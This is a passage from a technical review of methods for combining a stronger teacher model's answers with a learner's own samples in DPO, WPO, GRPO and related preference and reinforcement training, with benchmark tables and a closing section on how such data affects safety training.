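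The average gain they report over the pure sources, 6.03 points, matches the average of the four differences in the Tulu rows alone. The four differences for Llama average 3.0 points. Their reported lead of 3.05 points over two more complicated mixing methods also matches the Tulu rows alone, and the lead for Llama is about 1.8 points. The Llama figures are more relevant here because Tsai and colleagues also trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

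The best source also depended on the task. When Llama trained on its own answers rather than outside ones, its LC win rate was 5.7 points higher on mathematics prompts and 7.0 points higher on coding prompts, but 2.9 points lower on creative writing and 3.3 points lower on personal recommendations. Answer length did not explain these differences. Each category covers only part of AlpacaEval's 805 instructions, so the two smaller differences could be noise. The mathematics result fits the GSM8K scores from DNO, where always preferring the teacher's answer hurt most.

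Outside answers might help because they are more varied or because they are better. Li and Khashabi tried to get variety from the learner itself, by sampling at high temperatures and by asking it for a different answer each time. The best of these runs reached an LC win rate of 26.9 percent, compared with 29.4 percent for the mixed data. But the reward model scored these varied answers much lower than the mixed data, so the comparison does not separate variety from quality.

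Their filtering experiment suggests selecting outside pairs by quality. They kept between 10 and 50 percent of the UltraFeedback pairs, chosen by one of four criteria: total reward, probability under the learner, the gap between the two rewards, or the dissimilarity of the two answers. Selecting by total reward gave the best model at every size except 50 percent. Mixing the top 40 percent with an equal amount of the learner's data then improved on the unfiltered mix. For a developer with one teacher, this suggests discarding poor gold responses rather than those the learner is unlikely to produce. DNO's rule already does some of this, because a gold response that scores below 5 cannot be a positive.

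He and colleagues compared ways to combine the two sources within a pair. For each prompt, they collected four answers from their learner, Tulu-3-8B-SFT, and four from a pool of 17 open-weight models. The best arrangement paired one learner answer with each of the four outside answers and used the annotator's scores to pick the winner. Its average benchmark score was 1.38 points higher than with outside-only pairs and 2.56 points higher than with learner-only pairs. All the arrangements used four pairs per prompt with the same spread of score gaps. Mixing added only 0.65 points to a recipe that already selected for good scores and moderate gaps.

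### The teacher's share in the DNO runs

The most direct evidence for a single teacher comes from the runs in which Tsai and colleagues varied the number of learner samples, which also changed the teacher's share of the answers. That share can be calculated from their pair counts, because every pair that includes the gold response contains exactly one teacher answer.

| Run | Teacher's share of training answers (%) | LC win rate against GPT-4o (%) |
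|---|---|---|
| No gold response | 0 | 37.0 |
| Seven learner samples | 17 | 44.2 |
| Five learner samples | 26 | 43.9 |
| Three learner samples | 36 | 46.0 |
| One learner sample | 50 | 44.9 |

The LC win rate shows no trend as the teacher's share rises from 17 to 50 percent, but removing the teacher altogether lowers it by about 7 points. With one gold response per prompt, the share cannot exceed one half, so the equal mix that Li and Khashabi recommend is the maximum for this recipe. On the LC measure, at least, having some comparisons with the teacher seems to matter much more than having many, although these are single runs with very different numbers of pairs.

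*What Matters in Data for DPO?* tests the reverse, adding a little learner text to a dataset of outside answers. When the chosen outside answers were good, making 10 percent of the data on-policy raised the LC win rate from 34.5 to 39.4 percent, and 20 percent did no better. When the chosen answers were poor, the same additions gained less than 2 points. The set-ups differ too much to compare the numbers directly, but both sets of results suggest that the exact proportion is not worth much tuning once training includes some text from each source.

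### Outside answers first, own samples later

The best mix could also change from round to round. In *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) trained three models for two rounds, using either outside answers from UltraFeedback or the learner's own samples in each round. A small preference model, PairRM, ranked both kinds of answers. The three models included Zephyr, which had received only SFT, and Phi-2, a smaller model with 2.7 billion parameters.

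| Source in round 1, then round 2 | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Zephyr 7B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| Outside | 27.7 | 20.8 | 6.0 |
| Learner | 34.0 | 13.7 | 4.2 |
| Outside, outside | 27.8 | 23.8 | 6.4 |
| Outside, learner | 40.6 | 33.3 | 4.9 |
| Learner, outside | 36.4 | 22.2 | 5.7 |
| Learner, learner | 44.5 | 19.2 | 5.6 |

In the first round, Llama's LC win rate rose by 3.1 points with outside answers and 9.5 with its own samples, while Zephyr's rose by 12.7 with outside answers and 5.6 with its own samples. Zephyr reached 33.3 percent when outside answers came first and its own samples second, 11 points more than in the reverse order.

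Sun and colleagues explain this with two stages. In the "preference injection" stage, the learner's own samples rarely include anything the annotator would rate highly, so it gains most from varied outside text. In the later "preference fine-tuning" stage, the learner can already produce good answers and gains most from high-quality data. By this account, Llama was in the second stage from the start, Phi-2 never left the first, and Zephyr moved from the first to the second after a round of training on outside answers.

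To check that variety was the cause, they trained Zephyr on pairs in which Llama 3 8B Instruct had written both answers. These answers were better than the UltraFeedback ones but less varied. In the first round, Llama's answers raised Zephyr's win rate by 5.4 points, about as much as Zephyr's own samples did and less than half as much as UltraFeedback did. After a round of training on UltraFeedback, Zephyr's own samples added 12.5 points, Llama's answers added 8.6, and more UltraFeedback added 3.0.

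Of these experiments, this one comes closest to using a single teacher, and its result is discouraging for the first round, when a teacher might seem most useful. One stronger model's text may lack the variety that helped Zephyr early on. However, these runs replaced all of the learner's answers and never compared the two models' answers with each other, and DNO seems to get most of its benefit from that comparison.

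### Does the two-stage account predict anything?

Taken alone, the stages only describe the results, because Sun and colleagues define them by which data works better. Their boundary test gives the account something to predict. Before a round, it takes two learner answers and two outside answers to each prompt and asks the preference model to judge all four cross-comparisons. If the outside answers win more often, the developer should train on outside data, and otherwise on the learner's samples. (The printed formula for the resulting score counts outside wins, but their reading of it only makes sense for the learner's share of wins.)

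Sun and colleagues applied the test to the three models above and to Qwen2.5 1.5B and Pythia 6.9B, each from three starting points. The test picked the better source in 14 of the 15 cases, only three more than a developer would have gotten right by always choosing outside data. The better source never changed for four of the five models, so the evidence for a transition comes from Zephyr alone. The one miss was also on Zephyr. After a round on its own samples, Zephyr won 58 percent of the comparisons, but outside data then added 8.5 points and its own samples only 5.5.

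The test failed worse with SLiC-HF, a different preference loss. After a round of training on outside answers, Llama won 66 percent of the comparisons, so under the test it was supposed to train next on its own samples. Doing so cut its LC win rate from 28.9 to 12.7 percent.

The test therefore has some predictive value, but it only measures which source writes better answers. It would probably have failed for the Llama-written data too. UltraFeedback's answers beat the untrained Zephyr's in 60 percent of comparisons, and Llama's answers were better still, so the test would almost certainly have chosen Llama's answers over Zephyr's own. But the two sources gave nearly equal gains. The second half of the account, that a weak learner needs variety, may explain this, but the test does not measure variety.

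A DNO round already scores both sources, so it provides the same information with no extra work. By the third round of Tsai and colleagues' runs, Llama's average score had passed the teacher's, but Mistral's had not. If they had applied the boundary test literally, they would have dropped GPT-4o's text for Llama and trained Mistral only on GPT-4o's text.

DNO's pair rule makes a more gradual change by moving the teacher's text from the chosen side to the rejected side. In the Llama run, the teacher's share of all training answers even rose, from 28 percent in the first round to 32 percent in the third. Neither DNO study tested leaving the gold response out of the later rounds. This experiment would take few resources and would show whether the teacher's answers are still useful for comparison once the learner has caught up.

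### Does quality matter, or the gap?

A good gold response can improve a training pair by raising the quality of the chosen answer and by widening the gap between the chosen and rejected answers. Researchers disagree about which effect helps more, and this affects how strong a teacher a developer should pay for.

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* argues that the quality of the chosen answers matters more than the gap in quality between chosen and rejected answers. Its experiments train Tulu-3-8B-SFT on UltraFeedback prompts and use a reward model to measure quality. Improving the chosen answers while keeping the gap about constant raised the LC win rate by 8.7 points when the gap was large and by 7.1 when it was small. Widening the gap while keeping the same chosen answers raised it by only 1.4 and 0.8 points. The choice of rejected answer generally made little difference. When the best available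 answer was always chosen, the LC win rate stayed between 33.6 and 36.5 percent, whether the rejected answer was nearly as good or the worst of the five.

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a model can learn from the difference between two answers even if both are worse than what it already writes. In a toy experiment, Llama 3.2 3B Instruct started at 5.9 bold section headings per answer. SFT on answers with three headings lowered this to 4.4, as expected from imitation. DPO on pairs in which the preferred answer had three headings and the rejected one had two raised it to 81. The model had learned to use more headings and continued far past both examples, until nearly every word was a heading.

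Geng and colleagues then applied the idea to a realistic task by training Tulu-3-8B-SFT on pairs in which Qwen 2.5 3B wrote the chosen answer and Qwen 2.5 1.5B wrote the rejected one, with no annotator. The trained model's average over 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4. Training on the original Tulu 3 preference data, which used answers from much larger models and GPT-4o as the annotator, raised the average to 63.0. Relabelling the Qwen pairs with GPT-4o did not improve the result, giving an average of 62.9.

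A repeat of the experiment used all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models. Results improved as the average gap grew to about 0.55 points on a five-point scale, then levelled off. The quality of the chosen answers also mattered, but only up to the learner's own level.

Both papers find that the gap between chosen and rejected answers must be clear and that widening it further brings little. They disagree about the value of chosen answers that are better than the learner's own, which a teacher normally provides. Part of the disagreement may arise because the low-quality chosen answers in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* were worse than the learner's own, in which case Geng and colleagues would also expect better ones to help. The choice of benchmark may matter too, since the same improvement in chosen answers added 7 to 9 points on AlpacaEval but only 0.7 and 2.8 on GSM8K. But the benchmark cannot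 be the whole explanation, because the small Qwen models' pairs also did better than the original Tulu 3 data on AlpacaEval.

If Geng and colleagues are right, a teacher only moderately better than the learner might do almost as well as the strongest one available. Neither DNO study varied the strength of its teacher. Running DNO with gold responses from two or three models of different strength would test this.

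Two of the 21 pairings in Geng and colleagues' experiments made the learner worse. In both, the chosen answers came from the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model and the rejected ones from a smaller Qwen model, with either 32 or 14 billion parameters. During this training, both the chosen and the rejected answers became less probable. Geng and colleagues suspect that DPO was lowering the probability of rejected answers that were better than anything the learner could write. Developers who collect several teacher answers per prompt should therefore be careful about pairing them with each other. DNO avoids the problem by using only one teacher answer per prompt.

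A gap in average quality between preferred and rejected answers does not guarantee that training on them will improve the model. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) reports one case in which training Qwen3-8B to prefer a 7-billion-parameter search model's answers to those of its 3-billion-parameter sibling lowered Qwen3-8B's score on the question set MuSiQue by 1.3 points. It is also hard to tell what a gap consists of. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on pairs of mathematics solutions from a smaller model, using all four combinations of right and wrong answers. Every combination raised accuracy, from about 71.1 percent to between 71.9 and 73.0, even when both answers were wrong. Most of what the model learned from these pairs must therefore have been something other than which answer was correct.

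### When the source gives away the winner

One thing a model could learn from such pairs is the style of the preferred source. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, examine this problem for datasets in which one fixed model writes every chosen answer and another writes every rejected one. Take a surface feature such as bullet points, and let $p_c$ and $p_r$ be the fractions of the two models' answers that contain it. Someone who guesses the chosen answer from this feature alone, and tosses a coin when both or neither have it, will be right with probability

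$$\text{Acc} = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,\lvert p_c - p_r \rvert.$$

Collecting more data does not reduce this number, so each additional pair rewards the same shortcut. When the answers come from many models, a feature typical of one model appears sometimes in the chosen answer and sometimes in the rejected one, which makes the shortcut less reliable.

Their results are much less favourable to fixed pairs of models than those of Geng and colleagues. Training OLMo2-1B-SFT on answers from many models, ranked by an annotator, raised its average over four benchmarks by 4.8 points. Training it on the same prompts with answers from fixed pairs lowered the average by 0.14 points. Learners trained on fixed pairs improved less even though they separated chosen from rejected answers far more accurately during training. For one pair, a simple classifier using only formatting features perfectly distinguished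 the two models' answers to GSM8K problems.

Curci and colleagues did not remove the style differences and retrain, so the evidence linking the shortcut to the poor results is indirect. In a partial test, they drew the answers from nine models, ranked by benchmark performance rather than by an annotator. This improved on the average fixed pair by 0.4 to 1.2 points for three of four learners, but remained well below the annotated data. It is still unclear why a fixed pair worked so well for Geng and colleagues, since the two studies used different learners, prompts and models.

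The problem applies even to a single teacher because one model writes all the outside text. Suppose GPT-4o used bullet points in 80 percent of its answers and the learner in 30 percent. If the teacher always won, guessing the winner from bullet points would be right 75 percent of the time. Under the full DNO rule, learner wins cancel some of the teacher's wins, and pairs of learner answers don't link bullet points to winning as long as the annotator is indifferent to them. With the pair counts from Tsai and colleagues' Llama run, the figure would be 62 percent in the first round and 52 percent in the third, when the learner's style would be slightly more likely to win. Letting either side win therefore makes the teacher's style a poor guide to the label without adding teachers.

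The most dramatic evidence for this precaution comes from He and colleagues, who compared their mixed pairs with two one-sided versions, in which all the chosen answers came from one source and all the rejected answers from the other. They averaged scores across the benchmarks ArenaHard, WildBench and LiveBench.

| Pairs of one learner answer and one outside answer | Average score |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 16.9 |
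| Either side may win | 29.4 |
| Learner's answer always chosen | 23.4 |
| Outside answer always chosen | 15.9 |

The outside answers were high-scoring and the rejected learner answers low-scoring, so the pairs did not have the false labels that the SPIN rule produces. Even so, always choosing the outside answer left the model slightly worse than before training. He et al. attribute this to the learner's ability to recognize its own text from superficial patterns and to training that keeps lowering the probability of that text.

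This result conflicts with those of DNO-Restrictive, which also trains only on pairs where the teacher's answer was confirmed better, and which improved the learner in both DNO studies. The difference might come from the learning rate or the resampling between rounds, but no experiment has isolated the cause. Anyone who restricts the first round to such pairs should check the resulting model before starting the next round.

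### What model developers did

Two larger-scale recipes published by the Allen Institute for AI rely far more on outside text than DNO does.

*Tulu 3* (2024) sampled four models from a pool for each prompt and had GPT-4o rate their answers for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction following. The answer with the highest average rating became the chosen one, and a random lower-rated answer became the rejected one. For prompts reused from SFT, 96,911 pairs came entirely from outside models and 19,444 combined one answer from the learner with one from another model, so the learner wrote only about 8 percent of these answers. Adding them still improved average performance over using outside text alone.

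*Tulu 3* also reports that new prompts help more than new pairs. Expanding UltraFeedback from 64,000 to 383,000 pairs by recombining answers to the same prompts barely changed average performance and slightly lowered scores on GSM8K and AlpacaEval. DNO's rule also generates many pairs from a single prompt, which may be why extra learner samples helped DNO so little.

The strength of the outside models mattered more for a stronger learner. The developers' own mix beat UltraFeedback by 1.8 points for the 8-billion-parameter model and by 3.3 for the 70-billion-parameter model. They suggest that most of UltraFeedback's answers came from models weaker than the larger learner. Similarly, a gold response stored for a small model may do little for a larger one.

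*Olmo 3* (2025) used the fixed-pair method for its reasoning models, with Qwen3 32B writing the chosen answers and Qwen3 0.6B the rejected ones. The 7-billion-parameter learner averaged 70.3 before this stage. SFT on the chosen answers lowered the average to 64.5, even though the model that wrote them scored 83.2, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 72.9. The developers think the chosen answers were weaker than the data the learner had already imitated, so it could no longer improve by copying them but could still learn from how they differed from the rejected ones. This result qualifies the finding that SFT on a teacher's answers can match preference training, which came from learners that had received much less SFT.

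The developers then trained the model by reinforcement learning on its own answers, rewarding those that passed automatic checks. In single runs, the average reached 74.1 when this training followed DPO and 71.9 when it followed SFT directly. As with Zephyr, the successful order was outside text first, then the learner's own answers.

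## Bringing the teacher's answer closer to the learner

Developers can change the teacher's text or the weight it gets in training, rather than using less of it. The goal is to keep the knowledge in the teacher's answers while reducing the mismatch that makes text hard to learn from when the learner assigns it low probability.

### The teacher edits the learner's answer

*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced Contrastive Learning from AI Revisions (CLAIR). The learner answers each prompt, and a stronger model makes small improvements to the answer. The revision becomes the chosen answer and the original becomes the rejected one, so the method needs no annotator. In one example, Llama 3 8B Instruct miscounted the Parisian restaurants in a table, and GPT-4 Turbo corrected the count while keeping the outline of the answer.

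Small revisions leave fewer differences unrelated to quality. Turning a rejected answer into its revision took about 1,100 single-character edits on average, compared with about 1,600 to turn it into an answer that GPT-4 Turbo wrote from scratch.

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues compared the two kinds of pairs on the same 32,000 prompts. They also trained on pairs of the learner's own answers, ranked by GPT-4 Turbo. Besides DPO, they used a loss called APO-zero, which in the earlier notation is

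$$-\sigma\big(\beta h(y_w)\big) + \sigma\big(\beta h(y_l)\big).$$

Unlike DPO, this loss directly raises the chosen answer's probability. The table shows the change, in points, from the starting model's score on MixEval-Hard, a set of questions with known answers, and from its LC win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0.

| Chosen answer | MixEval-Hard, DPO | LC, DPO | MixEval-Hard, APO-zero | LC, APO-zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
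| Teacher's revision | +0.55 | +2.65 | +7.65 | +5.08 |
| Teacher's own answer | −5.00 | −2.89 | −1.70 | +0.89 |
| Better of two learner answers | +4.00 | +4.98 | +4.65 | +5.51 |

With either loss, revisions did much better than the teacher's own answers. But with DPO, ranking the learner's own answers worked best. The MixEval-Hard figures come from the best of 18 checkpoints. Averaged over all 18, revisions gained 2.93 points with APO-zero and lost 1.68 with DPO. Likelihood displacement may explain the difference, because a revision and its original probably have similar hidden embeddings.

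SFT on the teacher's own answers still raised the LC win rate by 6.99 points, more than any loss function did with revisions. The damage therefore came from always preferring these answers to the learner's, as in the one-sided pairs of He and colleagues.

A revision takes one teacher call per prompt, the same as a gold response. However, the teacher needs the learner's answer first, so developers cannot collect revisions before training or reuse them for another learner. In a DNO round, a revision could replace the gold response among the six candidates, and the annotator could then reject bad edits. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues tested only the version in which the revision is always preferred.

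### Giving improbable pairs less weight

Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *WPO*, leave the teacher's text unchanged. Their argument starts from an imaginary procedure in which the learner keeps sampling pairs of answers and the developer keeps only those already in the dataset. Each pair would then turn up in proportion to the product of its two answers' probabilities. Weighted Preference Optimization (WPO) approximates this by multiplying each pair's DPO loss by $w(x,y_w)\,w(x,y_l)$, where

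$$w(x,y) = \left(\frac{p_1}{q_1} \cdot \frac{p_2}{q_2} \cdots \frac{p_n}{q_n}\right)^{1/n}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens in the answer, and $p_t$ is the learner's probability for the answer's token at position $t$. The denominator $q_t$ is the average probability of a token sampled from the learner at that position, which equals the sum of the squared probabilities of all possible tokens. An answer typical of the learner therefore gets a weight of about 1. Averaging over tokens prevents long answers from getting weights near zero.

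Suppose the learner always chooses among three tokens with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The denominator is $0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.46$. A learner sample whose three tokens have probabilities 0.6, 0.6 and 0.3 gets a weight of 1.04, while a teacher's answer with probabilities 0.6, 0.1 and 0.1 gets 0.40. A pair containing both has a weight of 0.41, compared with 1.07 for a pair of such learner samples.

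The difference is smaller for real answers. *InCo-DPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that answers from Qwen2.5 72B had an average weight of 0.60 under Llama 3 8B Instruct, compared with 1.01 for Llama's own samples.

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) objects that a correct adjustment must divide the text's probability under the current model by its probability under the model that wrote it. The paper still found that WPO consistently improved on DPO.

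Zhou and colleagues tested the method on public UltraFeedback pairs and on a mixed dataset built much like DNO's, with GPT-4 Turbo as the teacher. They trained for one round and used at most one pair per prompt. The LC win rates below are averages over five runs.

| Data and loss | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 9.5 | 26.0 |
| Public pairs, DPO | 20.6 | 28.2 |
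| Public pairs, WPO | 24.4 | 33.8 |
| Mixed data, DPO | 37.9 | 44.2 |
| Mixed data, WPO | 42.0 | 45.8 |

On the mixed data, the weights added 4.1 points for Mistral and 1.6 for Llama, where the standard deviation between runs was about 1.2. Switching from public to mixed data helped far more, but it also changed the annotations.

Most of the benefit came from the rejected answer's weight, which worked about as well alone as both weights did together. Using only the chosen answer's weight was usually worse than plain DPO. This result fits the squeezing effect, in which pushing down improbable text causes the most trouble. It also suggests that developers need not reduce a pair's weight just because its chosen gold answer is improbable.

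WPO needs no extra sampling, but it can harm other abilities. On the mixed data, Llama's GSM8K accuracy fell from 75.8 percent to 66.7 percent with WPO and to 75.1 percent with DPO.

A later test also went badly for Llama. Wang and colleagues trained with WPO on four learner samples and one answer from Qwen2.5 72B. Llama's LC win rate was 36.1 percent, compared with 48.1 percent for plain DPO on its own samples. For Gemma 2 9B, WPO did better than plain DPO, at 72.3 percent compared with 68.4 percent. Llama also did badly when they used WPO without any complete teacher answers, so the WPO loss, rather than the teacher's answer, was probably the cause.

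All weights of this kind involve a trade-off because they reduce the influence of improbable text whether or not it is useful. A teacher's answer may be improbable because of its phrasing, which the learner doesn't need, or because it contains a fact or step that the learner could not have found alone. In WPO, a single improbable token has little effect because the weight averages over the whole answer. In a 300-token answer, one token that is a thousand times less probable than usual lowers the weight by only about 2 percent.

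### The learner finishes what the teacher starts

In Wang and colleagues' InCo-DPO, the teacher writes only the first few tokens of an answer and the learner writes the rest. The learner samples at a temperature of 0.6 instead of 0.8, which keeps its part closer to what it usually writes. A reward model scores five such answers per prompt, and DPO trains the learner on the best and worst.

The method relies on good openings leading to good answers. For Llama's own samples, the reward for the first 100 tokens correlated at 0.81 with the reward for the whole answer, although some answers were shorter than 100 tokens, which inflates the figure. In one example, the learner refused a request to describe a specific event, but the opening "A few years ago" led it to describe one in detail. The reward model scored the detailed version higher, but that version is only an improvement if the event is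 real.

The table shows results for Gemma 2 9B trained with DPO, with Qwen2.5 72B as the teacher. Arena-Hard is a benchmark of 500 difficult prompts.

| Answers in the pairs | Average reward | Average WPO weight | AlpacaEval LC (%) | Arena-Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by the teacher | 0.151 | 0.54 | 65.8 | 54.6 |
| Written by the learner | 0.147 | 0.91 | 68.4 | 56.8 |
| Started by the teacher, finished by the learner | 0.150 | 0.90 | 71.9 | 60.8 |
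| Written by the teacher, rewritten by the learner | 0.151 | 0.68 | 68.4 | 56.9 |

Openings shorter than 10 tokens raised the reward considerably and barely lowered the weight. Longer openings added little reward while the weight kept falling, and beyond 50 tokens the reward fell too. Openings of 2 to 10 tokens gave the best LC win rates.

Wang and colleagues tuned the opening length and learning rate for their method but took the settings for the learner-only runs from earlier work, which may exaggerate the gain. The lower temperature does not explain all of the gain, because the LC win rate was still 70.6 percent at a temperature of 0.8.

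Short openings need very little teacher text and make the choice of teacher less important. Gemma's LC win rate ranged from 57.2 to 65.9 percent with complete answers from three different teachers, but only from 70.1 to 71.9 percent with openings from the same teachers.

An opening of a few tokens from the teacher can set the direction of an answer, but it leaves out any fact or argument the teacher would have reached later. For Llama, these openings closed less than a third of the reward gap between the learner's answers and the teacher's.

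Rewriting the teacher's answers keeps more of their content. With DPO, rewriting was no better than using the learner's own answers, but with WPO it raised the length-controlled win rate to 75.7 percent, compared with 73.1 percent for teacher openings. Teacher openings did better on Arena-Hard, with 63.7 percent against 61.0 percent for rewriting. Rewriting also needs a prompt suited to each learner. A prompt that worked for Gemma could give Llama rewritten answers with lower rewards than Llama's own answers.

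### Teacher solutions in reinforcement learning

The same trade-off appears when a teacher's solutions enter the groups of answers that GRPO compares. GRPO weights each solution's contribution to the update by its advantage, which in the simplest version is its reward minus the group average. If every solution fails, all the advantages are zero and the learner learns nothing from the problem. *MAG* (2026), which trains agents to use websites, added up to two stored expert runs to each group after ten attempts with plain GRPO produced no lasting gain.

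*Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced an early version of this approach, called LUFFY. Each group contains one solution from DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, and seven from the learner. A correct solution gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0. If all seven learner solutions fail, the teacher's correct solution has an advantage of $7/8$ and each failure has $-1/8$. If all seven succeed, every advantage is 0, so the teacher's influence fades on problems the learner can already solve.

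GRPO assumes that the learner wrote the solutions. The usual correction for text from another model multiplies each token's update by the learner's probability divided by the teacher's. Yan and colleagues set the teacher's probability to 1, which lets them use stored solutions without recomputing probabilities. If the learner assigns probability $p$ to a teacher token, the gradient on that token's logit is then $p(1-p)$ times the advantage, which is close to zero when $p$ is small. In their experiments, training mainly reinforced teacher tokens that already had high probability under the learner, and the learner's solutions soon became less varied.

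LUFFY therefore replaces the ratio $p$ with $p/(p+0.1)$, which changes the push to $0.1\,p(1-p)/(p+0.1)^2$. Two papers from October 2026 use other corrections. *MOER* (Zhong, Yang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the full SFT push for tokens with a probability of at least 0.1 and reduces it in proportion to $p$ for less probable tokens. *HuatuoGPT-3* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses OnePO, which restores the full SFT push even for very improbable tokens, provided the teacher's answer has a positive advantage. The table shows the initial push for an advantage of 1, calculated from these formulas.

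| Learner's probability for the teacher's token | Plain ratio | LUFFY | MOER | OnePO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.999 |
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.082 | 0.099 | 0.990 |
| 0.1 | 0.090 | 0.225 | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.069 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.9 | 0.090 | 0.009 | 0.100 | 0.100 |

Ordinary DPO does not include this ratio, so a DNO developer would meet this problem only after adding a similar correction for each token.

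With LUFFY's correction, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 50.1 on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 45.5 for reinforcement learning on its own solutions and 48.2 for SFT followed by reinforcement learning. LUFFY also used 59 percent as much processor time as the two-stage method. With the plain ratio instead, the model improved quickly at first but ended about level with the one trained without a teacher.

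Chen, Xie and colleagues tested a more extreme case with an invented medicine that only the teacher's answers mentioned. The medicine's name was too improbable for a learner to find alone. The learner earned half the reward for learning the name and the full reward for recognizing that the medicine was fictitious. Standard training with mixed solutions stayed near zero, SFT followed by reinforcement learning stalled at half, and OnePO reached the full reward. *From Memorization to Absorption* (2026) also drops the ratio when the aim is to teach new knowledge.

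Zhong and colleagues have the opposite concern and limit the push on the least probable tokens to keep training stable. Their method beat the strongest earlier ones by only 0.5 points in mathematics and also included other changes. The best weighting probably depends on whether the learner lacks knowledge or mainly fails to use its knowledge reliably.

### Using a teacher's solution as a hint

MOER also gives the learner the opening of a teacher's solution to finish, and shortens these openings during training. If the completed solution is wrong, MOER replaces it with the teacher's full solution. Zhong and colleagues found that the learner gave its own continuations much lower probabilities than its ordinary solutions, because the opening had put it in a position it would rarely reach on its own. A continuation can therefore be off-policy even though the learner wrote it, which is another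 reason to keep openings short in preference training.

PrefixRL, the method in *Reuse your FLOPs* (Setlur, Wang and colleagues, 2026), gives the learner a problem with the first 40 to 80 percent of a correct solution and trains it only on the continuation it writes, not on the borrowed text. The learner also trains on the original problems without these openings. On three sets of competition-level mathematics problems, PrefixRL scored more than 10 points higher than the other methods tested, including LUFFY. Most of the borrowed solutions were the learner's own rare successes, but openings from a different model worked about equally well.

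On one problem, close to 90 percent of the learner's initial solutions used a theorem that many of the hints mentioned. During training it used that theorem less and turned to another that had appeared in under 2 percent of its solutions, so it was not simply copying the hints. The improvement also carried over to problems without hints. PrefixRL can therefore use information from improbable text without making that text more likely, but in these experiments it needed answers that a program could check.

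### When to stop using the teacher's answer

OnePO also drops a teacher's answer from the group unless it scores higher than the learner's best sample. Chen, Xie and colleagues tested this rule separately, starting from the same model. Training with every teacher answer brought early gains but later levelled off, while training with the rule reached a clearly higher reward. With both changes, OnePO scored 67.2 on the medical benchmark HealthBench, compared with 64.5 for SFT followed by reinforcement learning and 59.8 for reinforcement learning alone.

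Copying this rule into DNO would remove every S≻T pair, because these pairs exist only when a learner answer has outscored the gold response. The runs by Tsai and colleagues suggest that these pairs are among the most useful. A better adaptation would keep them and drop only the T≻S pairs on prompts where the learner's best answer already matches the gold response. For the first round, developers could test this on stored scores without new calls to the teacher or annotator.

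## When a teacher's answers weaken safety training

Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. In one comparison of seven data sources, ranking the learner's own answers produced the safest models, while always preferring a stronger model's answers produced some of the least safe. This is surprising because a teacher seems like a good source of refusals, especially for a learner that rarely refuses on its own.

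### Seven sources of preference pairs

In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained six Llama, Mistral and Qwen models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Each model first went through SFT on 50,000 general examples and 50,000 from SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, and then one round of DPO on 10,000 SafeRLHF prompts, with three passes over the pairs and $\beta = 0.1$. For each model, the DPO runs differed only in the source of the pairs.

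In three settings, a reward model picked the best and worst answers from candidates written by the learner alone, by six models of similar size, or by eleven models that included GPT-4o and four larger open-weight models. In three others, the rejected answer was always the learner's, and the chosen answer came from GPT-4o, from a larger open-weight model, or from SafeRLHF, where people had marked it as the better of two. The last setting used SafeRLHF's original pairs, both written by versions of the Alpaca model.

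GPT-4o then graded each trained model's replies to 100 harmful requests from 1 to 5, with 5 being the most harmful. The table shows the percentage of replies that received a 5.

| Training pairs | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B v0.1 | Mistral 7B v0.3 | Qwen2 7B | Qwen2.5 7B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learner's answers, ranked | 10 | 16 | 1 | 3 | 27 | 29 | 14.3 |
| Eleven models' answers, ranked | 25 | 30 | 4 | 5 | 30 | 39 | 22.2 |
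| Original SafeRLHF pairs | 22 | 27 | 4 | 25 | 35 | 41 | 25.7 |
| Six models' answers, ranked | 39 | 26 | 3 | 17 | 45 | 40 | 28.3 |
| GPT-4o always beats learner | 53 | 56 | 30 | 52 | 66 | 66 | 53.8 |
| Larger open model always beats learner | 47 | 50 | 33 | 62 | 69 | 68 | 54.8 |
| SafeRLHF's preferred answer always beats learner | 51 | 64 | 31 | 56 | 69 | 68 | 56.5 |

For every learner, training on its own ranked answers gave the lowest rate, and the three one-sided settings gave the highest. Each rate comes from 100 requests, so its standard error is at most 5 points. Chance cannot explain the gaps of 29 to 49 points between the GPT-4o pairs and the learner's own ranked answers. Repeating the experiment with prompts from HH-RLHF, another safety dataset, led to the same conclusion.

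The evidence against ranked pools is weaker. The eleven-model pool trailed the learner's own answers by only 2 or 3 points for three of the six learners, and it did better than them on average on a second measure, which counts any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a failure. On that measure, the average failure rate was 36 percent for the eleven-model pool, 54 percent for the learner's own answers, and 77 to 86 percent for the one-sided settings. The measure is crude, because a model can decline in other words, but the one-sided pairs had the worst average on both measures.

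*More is Less* reports no safety scores from before DPO, so its results don't show whether the one-sided pairs made the models less safe or only improved their safety less. It also doesn't test harmless requests that sound dangerous, so a model that refused everything would have received a perfect safety score.

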